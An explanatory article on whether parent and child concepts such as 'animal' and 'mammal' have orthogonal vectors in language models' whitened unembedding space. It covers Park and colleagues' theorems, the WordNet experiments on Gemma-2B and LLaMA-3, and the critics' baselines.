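# Are parent and child concepts orthogonal in language models?

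## The claim and the background it needs

Hierarchical orthogonality is a proposed geometric relationship between the vectors for nested meanings in large language models. Meanings nest when one is a kind of another, as a dog is a mammal and a mammal is an animal. Large language models produce text by predicting it one piece at a time, and they compute with vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Researchers in interpretability, who study how these models work internally, look for the vectors that correspond to particular meanings.

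Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, claim that a language model has a vector for a broad concept such as "animal". They call the broad concept the parent and a narrower one, such as "mammal", its child, because every word for a mammal is also a word for an animal. They claim that the parent's vector is orthogonal (at a right angle) to the differences between its children's vectors, such as the vector for "mammal" minus the vector for "bird". It should also be orthogonal to a child's vector minus the parent's. Park and colleagues derive these relations from assumptions about what a concept vector should do, and in the first version of their paper they tested them on 957 concepts in Gemma, an open model from Google. The right angles appear in one particular coordinate system, which they choose by a rule. They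 need a rule because of the way a language model turns vectors into probabilities.

### From text to probabilities

A model's vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Gemma-2B, the two-billion-parameter version that Park and colleagues used, has about 256,000 of them. Given some text x, the model computes a context embedding λ(x), the vector at its final layer and last token. In Gemma-2B this vector holds 2,048 numbers. Each token y in the vocabulary has a fixed vector of the same length, its unembedding vector γ(y). To score a token, the model multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. That sum is their inner product, written λ(x)·γ(y), and it is the token's logit. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token:

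P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′))

The sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Dividing one token's probability by another's cancels the sum and leaves

log [P(y₁ | x) / P(y₀ | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀))

The odds between two tokens thus depend on their unembedding vectors only through the difference between them, so adding the same vector to all 256,000 unembedding vectors changes no probability. Adding a vector v to the context embedding, a technique called steering, changes the log odds of y₁ over y₀ by v·(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)), whatever the text was.

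Inner products also define lengths and angles. The length of a vector is the square root of its inner product with itself. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, −1 if they point in opposite directions, and 0 if they are orthogonal.

### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a model represents a high-level concept as a direction in its vector space. It has become a very common working assumption. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 447 new papers in 2025 that used the term. The best-known illustration of the hypothesis comes from word vectors from 2013, in which "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman".

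*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) makes the idea precise. It defines a concept as any factor of variation that one can change in isolation, such as the gender of a word or the language it belongs to. Pairs of words that differ only in that factor, such as (king, queen) and (man, woman), specify the concept. The concept has a linear representation among the unembedding vectors if γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) − γ(man) and all other such differences point in the same direction, though their lengths may vary. The same concept has another direction among the context embeddings, which comes from pairs of texts such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England".

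The unembedding direction is used to measure a concept. Its inner product with a context embedding gives, up to a positive factor, the log odds of "queen" against "king". Adding the context direction to a context embedding intervenes on the concept, raising the odds of the female word without changing unrelated concepts. Here, "unrelated" means causally separable: each concept can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Gender and the English-French contrast are causally separable because all four combinations exist ("king", "queen", "roi", "reine"). The English-French and English-Russian contrasts are not, because a word's values on the two can't vary independently.

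Park and colleagues prove that, for separable concepts, the context direction of one has inner product zero with the unembedding direction of the other. These two vectors are in different spaces, but a claim that "animal" is orthogonal to "mammal minus bird" requires an angle between two vectors in the same space. The model's probabilities do not determine any such angle.

### Why the probabilities leave the angles open

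For any invertible matrix A and constant vector β, we can replace every unembedding vector γ(y) with Aγ(y) + β and every context embedding λ(x) with A^(−T)λ(x) without changing any probability the model assigns. Here A^(−T) is the transposed inverse of A, so the matrix and its inverse cancel in the inner product. The constant β adds the same amount to every logit for a given context, which doesn't change the softmax output.

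The angles between concepts can change. Suppose two concepts have unembedding directions (1, 0) and (2, 1), and the context embedding is (1, 1). The inner products with the context are 1 and 3, and the cosine between the two concepts is 0.89, so they look closely related. If A keeps (1, 0) in place and sends (2, 1) to (0, 1), the matching change turns the context embedding into (1, 3). The inner products are still 1 and 3, but the cosine between the concepts is now 0.

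Training compares the model's probabilities with real text, so, as Park and colleagues point out, it gives no reason to prefer one such coordinate system over another. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), which builds on their framework, starts from the same invariance. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes more broadly from freedoms of this kind that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they count as the same.

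Because A can be chosen freely, finding *some* coordinates in which a hierarchy shows right angles would prove very little. Any 2,048 vectors in a 2,048-dimensional space are mutually orthogonal under some choice of A, as long as none of them is a combination of the others. The original test had fewer than half that many concepts. A meaningful test needs coordinates chosen without using the hierarchy.

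### The causal inner product and whitening

Park and colleagues propose choosing an inner product under which concepts that can vary independently are orthogonal. This choice, which they call a causal inner product, gives angles a meaning. If there are enough separable concepts to span the space, it also makes a concept's unembedding direction and context direction coincide in the new coordinates. A single vector can then be used both to measure the concept and to steer the model with it.

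Finding such an inner product directly would require the directions of a great many concepts, so the paper uses word statistics instead. Knowing that a token drawn at random from the vocabulary is French barely helps predict whether it refers to a man or a woman. This applies to the vocabulary list, where each token counts once; in running text the two properties could well be correlated. The paper therefore assumes that, for separable concepts, the scores of a randomly drawn token on the two context directions are statistically independent. If a causal inner product exists, this assumption relates it to the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, Cov(γ), which describes how much each coordinate varies over the vocabulary and how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together.

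Making separable concepts orthogonal does not fully determine the inner product. It leaves one free scale per dimension, or 2,048 in Gemma-2B. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principle for setting these scales, and they take the simplest option, which gives the inner product of two difference vectors u and v as uᵀ Cov(γ)^(−1) v.

In practice one does not need to carry the matrix along. It is enough to transform the unembedding vectors once and then use the ordinary inner product. The transformation is

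g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ])

where E[γ] is the mean of all the unembedding vectors. Statisticians call it whitening. Subtracting the mean centres the cloud of tokens on zero. Multiplying by Cov(γ)^(−1/2) then squeezes the cloud in the directions where it is wide and stretches it where it is narrow, until the variance is 1 in every direction and no two coordinates correlate. The context embeddings undergo the opposite change, Cov(γ)^(1/2) λ(x), so the probabilities stay as they were.

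Whitening can greatly change the angle between two vectors. Suppose the tokens have two uncorrelated coordinates, with a standard deviation of 4 along the first and 0.5 along the second. The difference vectors (4, 0.5) and (4, −0.5) have a cosine of 0.97. After whitening they become (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their cosine is 0.

Whitening meets the requirement of a rule fixed in advance, because its formula uses the whole vocabulary and no list of concepts. The observed right angles depend on whitening. When Park and colleagues centred Gemma's unembedding vectors but didn't whiten them, the cosines between parent vectors and child-minus-parent vectors were no longer close to 0. So the claim is about the whitened geometry of the final layer. The softmax formula covers only that layer, and Lee and colleagues stress that the theory gives no guarantee for earlier ones.

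### An example in three dimensions

Suppose that in whitened coordinates the concept vectors are

animal = (1, 0, 0), mammal = (1, 1, 0), bird = (1, 0, 1)

The vectors for mammal and bird are each the animal vector plus a component of their own. Mammal minus bird is (0, 1, −1), and mammal minus animal is (0, 1, 0). Both differences have a first entry of 0, and only the first entry of animal is nonzero, so both are orthogonal to animal.

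| Pair of vectors | Inner product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| animal and (mammal − animal) | 0 | 0 |
| animal and (mammal − bird) | 0 | 0 |
| animal and mammal | 1 | 0.71 |
| mammal and bird | 1 | 0.50 |

The claim is that the vector for "animal" is orthogonal to the vector for "mammal" minus the vector for "animal", a difference that represents what distinguishes a mammal from other animals. The "animal" and "mammal" vectors are not orthogonal to each other, though readers often think this is the claim. They are 45 degrees apart, and they should be similar, since every mammal is an animal. Theorem 8 of Park and colleagues contains four orthogonality relations of this kind, (a) to (d). The first row of the table is an instance of (a), in which the parent is orthogonal to the child minus the parent. The second row is an instance of (b), in which the parent is orthogonal to the difference of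 two children.

The toy vectors also show the reasoning behind the claim. Let the whitened unembedding vector of "dog" be (1, 1, 0) and that of "sparrow" be (1, 0, 1). Adding the animal vector to a context embedding raises both logits by 1, so animals become more likely but the odds of "dog" against "sparrow" stay the same. If the animal vector had a positive component along mammal minus bird, steering towards animals would also favour dogs over sparrows. The proof in the 2024 paper generalises this argument.

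Relation (a) depends on the vectors' lengths as well as their directions. If we double the mammal vector to (2, 2, 0), its direction stays the same, but mammal minus animal becomes (1, 2, 0), and its cosine with animal is 0.45 instead of 0. The relation holds exactly when projecting the child's vector onto the parent's gives the parent's vector. The 2024 paper therefore had to give each concept a vector with a definite length, whereas the 2023 paper used only directions.

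### WordNet

Testing the claim beyond a few hand-picked animals requires a large hierarchy that someone else has built. Park and colleagues took theirs from WordNet, a lexical database that groups English words into synsets, which are sets of synonyms that express one distinct concept. Some links between synsets record that one concept is a kind of another. A label such as mammal.n.01 stands for the first meaning of the noun "mammal".

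One word can belong to several synsets. WordNet has separate entries for "trunk" as part of a car, part of a tree and the nose of an elephant, but a language model has a single unembedding vector for the token "trunk" in all its senses. Any list of tokens for a WordNet concept therefore includes some whose vectors also reflect other meanings.

WordNet's hierarchy is also less tidy than the toy example. When a synset has more than one parent, Park and colleagues use only one of them, and when a parent has only one child, they merge the two. The entries under animal.n.01 include "chordate" and "invertebrate", which few people would name first, so to illustrate the animal concept they did not use WordNet. Instead, they had ChatGPT-4 generate lists of words for mammals, birds, fish, reptiles, amphibians and insects, and inspected the lists by hand.

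### The exchange from 2024 to 2026

Park and colleagues posted the first version of the hierarchy paper on 3 June 2024, and it won first prize that summer at a workshop on mechanistic interpretability at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. On 27 September 2024, Satvik Golechha and Nandi Schoots responded on the forum LessWrong with *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, which reported the same right angles for emotion words and for lists of random words. Kiho Park replied in the comments, disputing one of their plots but agreeing that the original experiments "lacked sufficient baselines". He pointed to a second version of the paper, dated 9 October 2024, which added several baselines.

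The critics followed with a longer post containing theoretical arguments on 7 December 2024, which they developed into a contribution to the blog track of ICLR, another of the field's main conferences. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, by Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, is dated 28 April 2025 and calls the orthogonality results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". At ICLR 2025 in Singapore, Park and colleagues gave an oral presentation on 25 April, and the critics showed a poster.

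In the later paper *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), Marinov, Sharma and colleagues apply the causal inner product to eight European languages. They concede that whitening in a high-dimensional space can produce near-orthogonality by itself, so they look mainly at the pairs that depart from it. In a September 2026 survey, Lee and colleagues judge that the results on random concepts weakened the earlier empirical claims about separable concepts, and they doubt that the random-parent comparison in the revised hierarchy paper resolves the problem.

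## The derivation from what a concept vector should do

The argument about dogs and sparrows becomes a theorem once we specify exactly which concepts lie under which, what adding a concept vector may change, and how long the vector is. In their 2024 paper, Park and colleagues start with the hierarchy. They assign each attribute w, such as "is a mammal", the set Y(w) of tokens that have it. A concept z is subordinate to w if Y(z) is a subset of Y(w). The definition requires only set inclusion, so the sets don't have to be meaningful.

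The same idea covers contrasts between two attributes. Dog versus cat is subordinate to "is a mammal", because dogs and cats are both mammals. Parrot versus eagle is subordinate to the categorical concept {mammal, bird, fish}, because parrots and eagles both fall under the value "bird". Dog versus eagle is not subordinate to bird versus mammal, because dogs are mammals and eagles are birds.

### What adding the vector may change

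In the 2023 theory, adding a concept's vector to a context embedding had to make that concept more likely without affecting causally separable concepts. This requirement is too weak for hierarchies. Two concepts are causally separable only if every combination of their values can exist. "Is an animal" and "mammal versus bird" are not causally separable, because every mammal is an animal. A vector that made animals more likely but also favoured mammals over birds would therefore still have qualified as an animal vector.

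Definition 3 in the 2024 paper rules this out. A vector v represents a binary concept W if, for every transformed context embedding ℓ and every α > 0,

P(W = 1 | ℓ + αv) > P(W = 1 | ℓ)

P(Z | ℓ + αv) = P(Z | ℓ)

where the second line holds for every concept Z that is either causally separable from W or subordinate to it. For a contrast such as mammal versus bird, we have to read P(Z) as a relative probability: the chance of a bird, given that the next token is a mammal or a bird. The overall probabilities of mammals and of birds both have to rise when animals become more likely. Only the odds between them stay fixed.

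### Theorem 4: constant projection

Definition 3 has a strong consequence, because any two tokens form a contrast. Take "dog" and "sparrow". Both are animals, so the contrast between them is subordinate to "is an animal", and adding the animal vector must not change their odds. Adding a vector u to the context changes the log odds of two tokens by the inner product of u with their difference, which gives

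u·(g(dog) − g(sparrow)) = 0

The same holds for every other pair of animal tokens, so they all have the same inner product with u. The argument also applies to any two non-animals, such as "table" and "river", so all non-animal tokens share a single value too. Adding u has to make animals more likely, so the value for animals must be higher than the value for non-animals. We write b for this difference when u has length 1.

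All that remains is to choose the origin. Adding a constant to every unembedding vector changes no probability, so we can shift the tokens along u until the non-animals are at 0. That yields Theorem 4:

u·g(y) = b if y is in Y(w), and u·g(y) = 0 otherwise

"Cat" is exactly as much of an animal as "dog", in other words.

Suppose that in some context animals have a total probability of 20%, with "dog" at 10% and "sparrow" at 5%. If we add enough of the vector to raise the animal tokens' logits by 1 relative to the rest, the odds of an animal grow by a factor of 2.72 and their total probability rises to 40%. "Dog" rises to 20% and "sparrow" to 10%, so "dog" is still twice as likely as "sparrow". The probabilities of the non-animal tokens all shrink by the same factor.

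The shift that puts non-animals at 0 depends on the concept. Park and colleagues show that one origin can work for many concepts if there are as many linearly independent concept directions as dimensions, 2,048 in Gemma-2B. In their experiments they instead use the mean of all unembedding vectors, reasoning that a random token then has a projection close to 0 in any direction. The resulting error is small for concepts with few tokens. If 1,000 of the 256,000 tokens belong to a concept, centring on the mean moves the non-members away from 0 by 0.4% of the gap between members and non-members.

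### Definition 5: the length of the vector

Definition 5 sets the length of a concept's vector equal to the gap b. Write v(w) for the resulting vector, b times u. Its inner product with each of the concept's tokens is b², which is also its own squared length:

v(w)·g(y) = |v(w)|² if y is in Y(w), and 0 otherwise

If we project any animal token onto the animal vector, we get the animal vector itself. The better a concept's tokens stand apart from the rest of the vocabulary, the longer its vector. If several vectors qualify, the definition picks the longest. This rule shouldn't matter for a real vocabulary, because the tokens spread out in all 2,048 dimensions and so at most one vector can qualify for each concept.

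Once attribute vectors have defined lengths, subtracting one from another gives a vector for the contrast between the two attributes. Park and colleagues prove that v(bird) − v(mammal) represents the contrast of mammal versus bird in the sense of Definition 3. Adding this vector raises the odds of birds relative to mammals without changing the odds among birds or among mammals.

### Theorem 8: the four orthogonality relations

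Theorem 8 assumes that all the concepts involved have vectors of this kind.

| Relation | Vector | Orthogonal to | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | parent | child minus parent | animal; mammal − animal |
| (b) | parent | difference of two children | animal; bird − mammal |
| (c) | contrast of two parents | contrast of two children of one of them | animal − plant; bird − mammal |
| (d) | one step down the hierarchy | the next step down | animal − organism; mammal − animal |

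The first step in the proof of (a) is to find which tokens the vector v(mammal) − v(animal) affects. By constant projection, its inner product with a token is |v(mammal)|² − |v(animal)|² for every mammal, −|v(animal)|² for every other animal, and 0 for everything else. Because the vector separates mammals from other animals and has the same inner product with all tokens in each group, it represents the contrast "other animals versus mammals", which is subordinate to "is an animal". The proof then concludes that v(animal) is orthogonal to v(mammal) − v(animal) "by the property of the causal inner product".

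Relation (b) follows by subtraction. If v(animal) is orthogonal to v(bird) − v(animal) and to v(mammal) − v(animal), it is also orthogonal to their difference, v(bird) − v(mammal).

The animal part of (c) is the same as (b). The plant part needs a separate argument because birds and mammals are not kinds of plant. Both are non-plants, so the contrast between them is subordinate to the feature "is a plant" through its negative value. The proof then uses the property of the causal inner product again to show that v(plant) is orthogonal to v(bird) − v(mammal).

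Relation (d) follows from (a) and the Pythagorean theorem. By (a), a parent's vector is orthogonal to the step down to its child, so the squared length of the step is the child's squared length minus the parent's. The squared lengths of the steps from organism to animal and from animal to mammal therefore add up to the squared length of the direct step from organism to mammal, which happens only if the two steps are orthogonal.

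### The assumption behind relation (a)

This proof depends mostly on the phrase about the causal inner product. The 2023 definition of that product covers only causally separable concepts, and a parent is not causally separable from a contrast between its children. Lee and colleagues describe the hierarchy theory as still requiring features to be causally separable, which makes the gap easy to overlook.

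Constant projection doesn't fill the gap either. It makes the parent's vector orthogonal to differences between the parent's *tokens*, such as g(dog) − g(sparrow), whereas relation (a) is about the difference between two *concept vectors*. An invented vocabulary of four tokens in two dimensions shows that these can come apart. Let

dog = (1, 1), sparrow = (1, 0), table = (0, 0), river = (0, 0)

The vectors that satisfy Theorem 4 and Definition 5 are animal = (1, 0), mammal = (0, 1) and bird = (½, −½). The animal vector, for instance, has an inner product of 1 with both "dog" and "sparrow" and 0 with the other two, and its squared length is 1. Adding it to a context does not change the odds of "dog" against "sparrow", as Definition 3 requires. Yet mammal minus animal is (−1, 1), which has a cosine of −0.71 with animal, and relation (b) also fails.

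A change of coordinates can restore both relations without changing any probability. It moves "dog" to (2, 0) and "sparrow" to (0, 2), and adjusts the context embeddings to compensate.

| | Original coordinates | Changed coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| dog, sparrow | (1, 1), (1, 0) | (2, 0), (0, 2) |
| animal vector | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| mammal vector | (0, 1) | (2, 0) |
| bird vector | (½, −½) | (0, 2) |
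| cosine of animal and (mammal − animal) | −0.71 | 0 |
| cosine of animal and (mammal − bird) | −0.32 | 0 |

Projections are exactly constant in both columns. No two of the concepts animal, mammal and bird are causally separable, so the 2023 definition gives no reason to prefer either column.

The proof in the 2024 paper does add a reason for orthogonality. If v(animal) were not orthogonal to the contrast vector, v(mammal) − v(animal), then adding v(animal) could change the contrast, which would be a contradiction. But in the left-hand column they are not orthogonal, and adding v(animal) still doesn't change the odds between mammals and other animals. A contradiction arises only if the contrast vector also describes how the tokens differ. It is enough if the contrast vector is a combination of differences between animal tokens, because v(animal) is orthogonal to all of those. In the right-hand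 column the contrast vector is (1, −1), which is half of "dog" minus "sparrow", but in the left-hand column the two point in different directions.

The proof therefore assumes, without stating it, that the causal inner product also aligns concept vectors with token differences for subordinate concepts. Park and colleagues proved this alignment in 2023 for concepts defined by word pairs, such as male versus female, given enough separable concepts. The 2024 proof applies the property to parents and children without a separate argument.

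One adds a concept vector to a context but multiplies a context by a token difference. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* proves that no nonzero map from one kind of object to the other stays the same under every change of coordinates, so the map has to come from an inner product. On this view, the dispute between Park and colleagues and their critics is about which inner product supports the orthogonality of parent and child concepts.

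The earlier paper *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with the hierarchy paper, has a related gap. Jiang and colleagues study a simplified model of text in which each token is a combination of yes-or-no concepts. They prove that the token difference for one concept is orthogonal to the context difference for an unrelated one. To prove that two token differences are orthogonal, they also have to assume that each concept has the same direction in both spaces. This was nearly true in simulations with three to seven concepts, where the average cosines between the two directions were 0.97 to 0.99. The cosines were lower in LLaMA-2, and Jiang and colleagues warn that real models can violate the conditions. In their theorem, every combination of concepts also has a positive probability, including a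 mammal that is not an animal, so the theorem can't supply the missing step for hierarchies.

The free scales of the causal inner product matter here too, because relation (a) can hold for one choice of scales and fail for another. Suppose two separable concepts in the right-hand column of the table lay along (1, 1) and (1, −1). Doubling the tokens' extent along (1, −1) would keep those two concepts orthogonal, but it would change the cosine between animal and mammal minus animal from 0 to 0.6.

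### Whitening supplies the missing step

In practice Park and colleagues use whitened coordinates, and in an idealised version of these we can prove relation (a) without the extra assumption. The following calculation is not in their paper. Let the vocabulary have V tokens, and suppose that the transformed tokens have the identity as their second-moment matrix:

(1/V) Σ g(y) g(y)ᵀ = I

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose also that the concept w has a vector with exactly constant projection. Applying both sides of the equation to v(w) gives

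v(w) = (1/V) Σ g(y) (g(y)·v(w)) = (|v(w)|² / V) × (the sum of g(y) over the tokens in Y(w))

because every token outside Y(w) contributes nothing. Taking the inner product with v(w) once more gives |v(w)|² = |v(w)|⁴ |Y(w)| / V, where |Y(w)| is the number of tokens in the set. Hence

|v(w)|² = V / |Y(w)|

and when we put this back into the previous line, v(w) turns out to be the mean of the concept's tokens. This is what relation (a) needed. Both the child's vector and the parent's are now averages of the parent's tokens, so their difference is a combination of token differences within the parent.

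For two concepts w and z with such vectors, the same method gives

v(w)·v(z) = V × |Y(w) ∩ Y(z)| / (|Y(w)| × |Y(z)|)

where Y(w) ∩ Y(z) is the set of tokens they share. If z is a child of w, the shared tokens are all of Y(z), and the expression reduces to V / |Y(w)|, the squared length of the parent. That is relation (a). Relations (b) and (d) follow as before, and so does (c) when the two parents have no tokens in common.

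Suppose 1,000 of 256,000 tokens are animals, including 200 mammals and 200 birds. The animal vector has a squared length of 256 and the mammal vector 1,280. Their inner product is 256, so (a) holds, and the cosine between them is 0.45.

These formulas depend only on the sizes and overlaps of the lists. Any nested lists that have vectors with constant projection therefore satisfy (a), whatever words they contain. This partly explains why Golechha and colleagues found the orthogonality "practically everywhere", although made-up lists need not have exact vectors. For nested lists of random tokens, a different calculation gives approximately the same result.

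Whitening in practice also subtracts the mean, so the non-members of a concept can't all have a projection of exactly 0. The relations still hold if members and non-members form two groups, each with a constant projection. Every inner product in the formula, including the squared lengths, then falls by exactly 1, and this 1 cancels because the relations involve only differences between inner products.

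### Siblings come out orthogonal

The formula also conflicts with a prediction in the 2024 paper. Mammals and birds share no tokens, so their vectors have an inner product of 0, or −1 after centring, which in the example above is a cosine of −0.0008. Park and colleagues expected siblings to be substantially similar, because v(mammal) and v(bird) both contain v(animal). They do both contain it, and it contributes 256 to their inner product, but in the idealised case the parts that distinguish them point away from each other and contribute −256.

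The conflict appears even without whitening. Under Theorem 4, every bird token has an inner product of 0 with the mammal vector. If the bird vector is an average of bird tokens, its inner product with the mammal vector must also be 0. The earlier three-dimensional example, where mammal and bird had a cosine of 0.5, satisfied (a) and (b) but not Theorem 4, because the inner product of its mammal vector (1, 1, 0) with "sparrow" (1, 0, 1) is 1.

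So the similarity between sibling vectors in Gemma is a departure from exact constant projection, with birds scoring somewhat above zero on the mammal vector. This is plausible for a model that has learned what birds and mammals have in common, and it is probably more informative about the model than relation (a), but Theorem 4 does not describe it.

### How much exact constant projection demands

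Since (a) follows almost automatically once the vectors exist, the theory's main empirical claim is that they exist. An exact concept vector must satisfy one equation for each of about 256,000 tokens, but it has only 2,048 entries. One can treat finding it as a regression that predicts whether each token belongs to the concept, coded as 1 or 0, from the token's coordinates. An exact vector exists only if the regression explains all of the variance. For a randomly chosen list of tokens, it would explain 0.8% on average (2,048/256,000).

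Small concepts pose a further problem. In the idealised case, a concept with 50 tokens, the minimum in the WordNet experiments, needs a vector with a squared length of 5,120. A token vector's projection can't be longer than the vector itself, so each of the 50 tokens would need a squared length of at least 5,120, while the average over the whitened vocabulary is 2,048.

Directly after Theorem 4, Park and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent is unlikely to find vectors that fit this description exactly. They expect the projections of a concept's tokens to scatter around b, and those of other tokens around 0, with a spread that is small compared with b. Jiang and colleagues do prove that gradient descent makes a concept's directions line up perfectly, but only in the limit and only for a simplified part of the training problem.

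Without exactness, relation (a) is only a loose test of constant projection. Suppose each concept vector is the mean of its token vectors, in any coordinate system. Then v(animal)·v(mammal) is the average score of the mammal tokens on the animal vector, and |v(animal)|² is the average score of all animal tokens on it. Relation (a) holds whenever these two averages are equal, even if individual mammals score very differently from one another. It doesn't depend on the scores of non-animal tokens.

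Even when the child's and parent's averages differ, the cosine stays near 0 if the child is small. If the child's tokens make up a share p of the parent's and score a fraction δ above the parent's average, the cosine in relation (a) is about δ × √(p / (1 − p)), using the lengths from the idealised case. For example, if mammals make up a fifth of the animal tokens and score 10% above the animal average, the cosine is 0.05. For a child with a fiftieth of the parent's tokens, a score 50% above the average would give a cosine of only 0.07. A cosine near 0 is therefore weak evidence that the projections are constant, and looking at the projections directly is a better test.

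The projections have to be checked on tokens that weren't used to fit the vector. A vector with 2,048 free entries can give any 50 linearly independent tokens the same projection, even if they have nothing in common. A vector for "dog", "sandwich", "running" and 47 other arbitrary words would fit those words perfectly, but there would be no reason for it to give a 51st word the same projection. Park and colleagues held out 30% of each concept's words and measured the projections on those.

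## What was measured across WordNet

Park and colleagues estimated vectors for 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts in Google's Gemma-2B, then repeated the noun analysis on Meta's LLaMA-3-8B. They needed only the unembedding vectors and did not have to run either model on text. The results therefore describe only the output layer and don't show how a model represents a mammal while reading about one.

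### From synsets to token lists

The token list for a concept contains every word in any synset below it in WordNet, so "dog" is on the lists for both mammal.n.01 and animal.n.01. Park and colleagues added plural forms of the nouns and several tenses of the verbs, each with and without a capital letter. They used only tokens that begin with a space, because Gemma produces those when it starts a new word. They then dropped every synset with fewer than 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary.

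These rules affect which words a concept includes. "dog", "dogs", "Dog" and "Dogs" are separate tokens, so a list of 50 can come from as few as 13 nouns. Some of the capitalized forms are also proper names. A list with "turkey" also has "Turkey", which in most texts is a country, and the list of songbirds includes "Robin" and "Jay". The lists leave out animals whose names Gemma splits into several tokens, and names of more than one word, such as "sea turtle". Because of the threshold of 50, the branch under "animal" has only 15 concepts, counting "animal" itself. The narrowest are groups such as passerines (perching birds) and odd-toed ungulates (horses and their relatives), and there is no concept for "dog" or "cat".

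WordNet lists dogs under both canines and domestic animals, and the token "dog" stays on both lists. Park and colleagues use a single parent in such cases but give no rule for choosing it. Nava and Wyart (2026) repeated part of the experiment on Gemma-2B with a different clean-up in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. They chose the parent that puts a concept deepest in the hierarchy and left out words with several senses among their candidates.

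### Held-out tokens

For each concept, Park and colleagues fitted a vector to 70% of the tokens and projected the other 30% onto it. They fitted the vector with a variant of linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a method that finds a direction separating a class while keeping variation within the class small. They divided each projection by the vector's squared length. If Theorem 4 held exactly, every member of the concept would score 1 and every other token 0.

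The method sets the vector's length so that the training tokens average exactly 1, whatever words are on the list, so only the held-out tokens provide a test. In Gemma, the held-out tokens averaged close to 1 for most of the noun concepts, while random tokens averaged close to 0. When Park and colleagues shuffled the unembedding vectors, so that each token got another token's vector, the held-out average dropped to about 0. They found the same pattern for Gemma's verbs and for the nouns in LLaMA-3. The LLaMA-3 plots cover a little over 400 concepts, presumably because that model's vocabulary is about half the size of Gemma's and fewer synsets reach 50 words.

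Some of this success may come from word forms instead of categories, because the vectors for "dog" and "dogs" are likely to be similar whatever the concept. Park and colleagues describe splitting each concept's words at random and don't mention keeping the forms of one noun together. If all four forms of a noun are in the vocabulary, a held-out form has a 97% chance under such a split of having at least one of the other three in the training set.

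A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose we list random nouns, each in all four forms, and forms of the same noun have a cosine of 0.5 while different nouns have a cosine of 0. If we use the average of the training tokens as the concept vector, held-out tokens will still score about 0.5, even though the nouns share no common meaning. The shuffled baseline can't rule this out, because shuffling removes the similarity between "dog" and "dogs" as well as any similarity between dogs and cats. Nava and Wyart built their vocabulary from dictionary forms, which should avoid most of the problem, and they also found that held-out tokens project more strongly onto their concept's vector than random tokens do.

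### Similar concepts have similar vectors

Park and colleagues next compared every noun concept with every other. One heatmap shows how close two concepts are in WordNet, measured as 1/(1 + the number of links between them). A parent and child are one link apart and score 0.5, while siblings, like a grandparent and grandchild, are two links apart and score 0.33. A second heatmap shows the cosines between the concept vectors, and its bright and dark patches fall in much the same places. Park and colleagues rely on this visual match and report no correlation coefficient.

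Some of the match doesn't depend on meaning. A parent and child share tokens, and this alone makes their vectors similar, whatever the words are. These parent-child similarities still appear in a third heatmap, made from shuffled vectors.

Siblings, by contrast, usually share few tokens, and their cosines fall to about 0 after shuffling. With the original vectors, their cosines are clearly positive, including in a close-up of the 15 animal concepts. The sibling pattern therefore comes from how the model arranges words, not from how the lists overlap. *Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs*, an earlier workshop poster by Park, Choe and colleagues, had already compared WordNet's links with the cosines, but it had no shuffled heatmap, so readers could not tell the two effects apart.

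### The parent and the step to its child

The main result concerns relation (a). For each noun concept, Park and colleagues computed the cosine between the parent's vector and the child-minus-parent vector. It is close to 0 across the hierarchy, whether they estimate each concept from all its tokens or from its own random 70% of tokens. Replacing the parent with a random concept gives cosines far from 0. However, shuffled vectors also give right angles as long as all the tokens are used.

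Relation (d), which compares one step down the hierarchy with the next, also gives cosines near 0. This result adds less evidence than a separate experiment would, because (d) follows from (a). Verbs show the same pattern, but many verb concepts have no parent in the data, so the plot for (a) covers only about 200 of them and the plot for (d) about 100. For both relations, the results for nouns in LLaMA-3 match those in Gemma. Park and colleagues did not test relations (b) and (c) at this scale.

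Nava and Wyart recomputed the cosines for relation (a) in Gemma with their own word list and choice of parents. They also found values close to but not exactly 0, so the result doesn't seem to depend on stray proper names or on the choice of parent.

It is harder to tell how close the cosines are to 0, because Park and colleagues report no mean or standard deviation for them. They plot the values on an axis from about −1 to 0.25, where a cosine of 0.03 is difficult to distinguish from one of 0.06, and they again presented the results as plots in their ICLR talk. The tests on the 593 noun concepts are also far from independent. "Horse", for example, is on the lists for odd-toed ungulates, ungulates, mammals, chordates and animals, so its vector contributes to several of the cosines.

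### Siblings should be orthogonal, but are not

Exact constant projection would make siblings orthogonal in whitened coordinates, so their positive cosines indicate how far the vectors depart from it. Park and colleagues report no numerical sibling cosines for WordNet, but in a LessWrong reply to critics, Park used the critics' word lists to calculate a cosine of 0.2246 between the vectors for "sadness" and "joy". If both vectors were averages of their tokens and equally long, the joy words would score 0.22 on average on the sadness vector, compared with 1 for the sadness words. Adding enough of the sadness vector to a context to multiply the odds of a sadness word against an unrelated word by 2.72 would then multiply the odds of a typical joy word against the same unrelated word by 1.25. Under Definition 3, the joy word's odds should not change.

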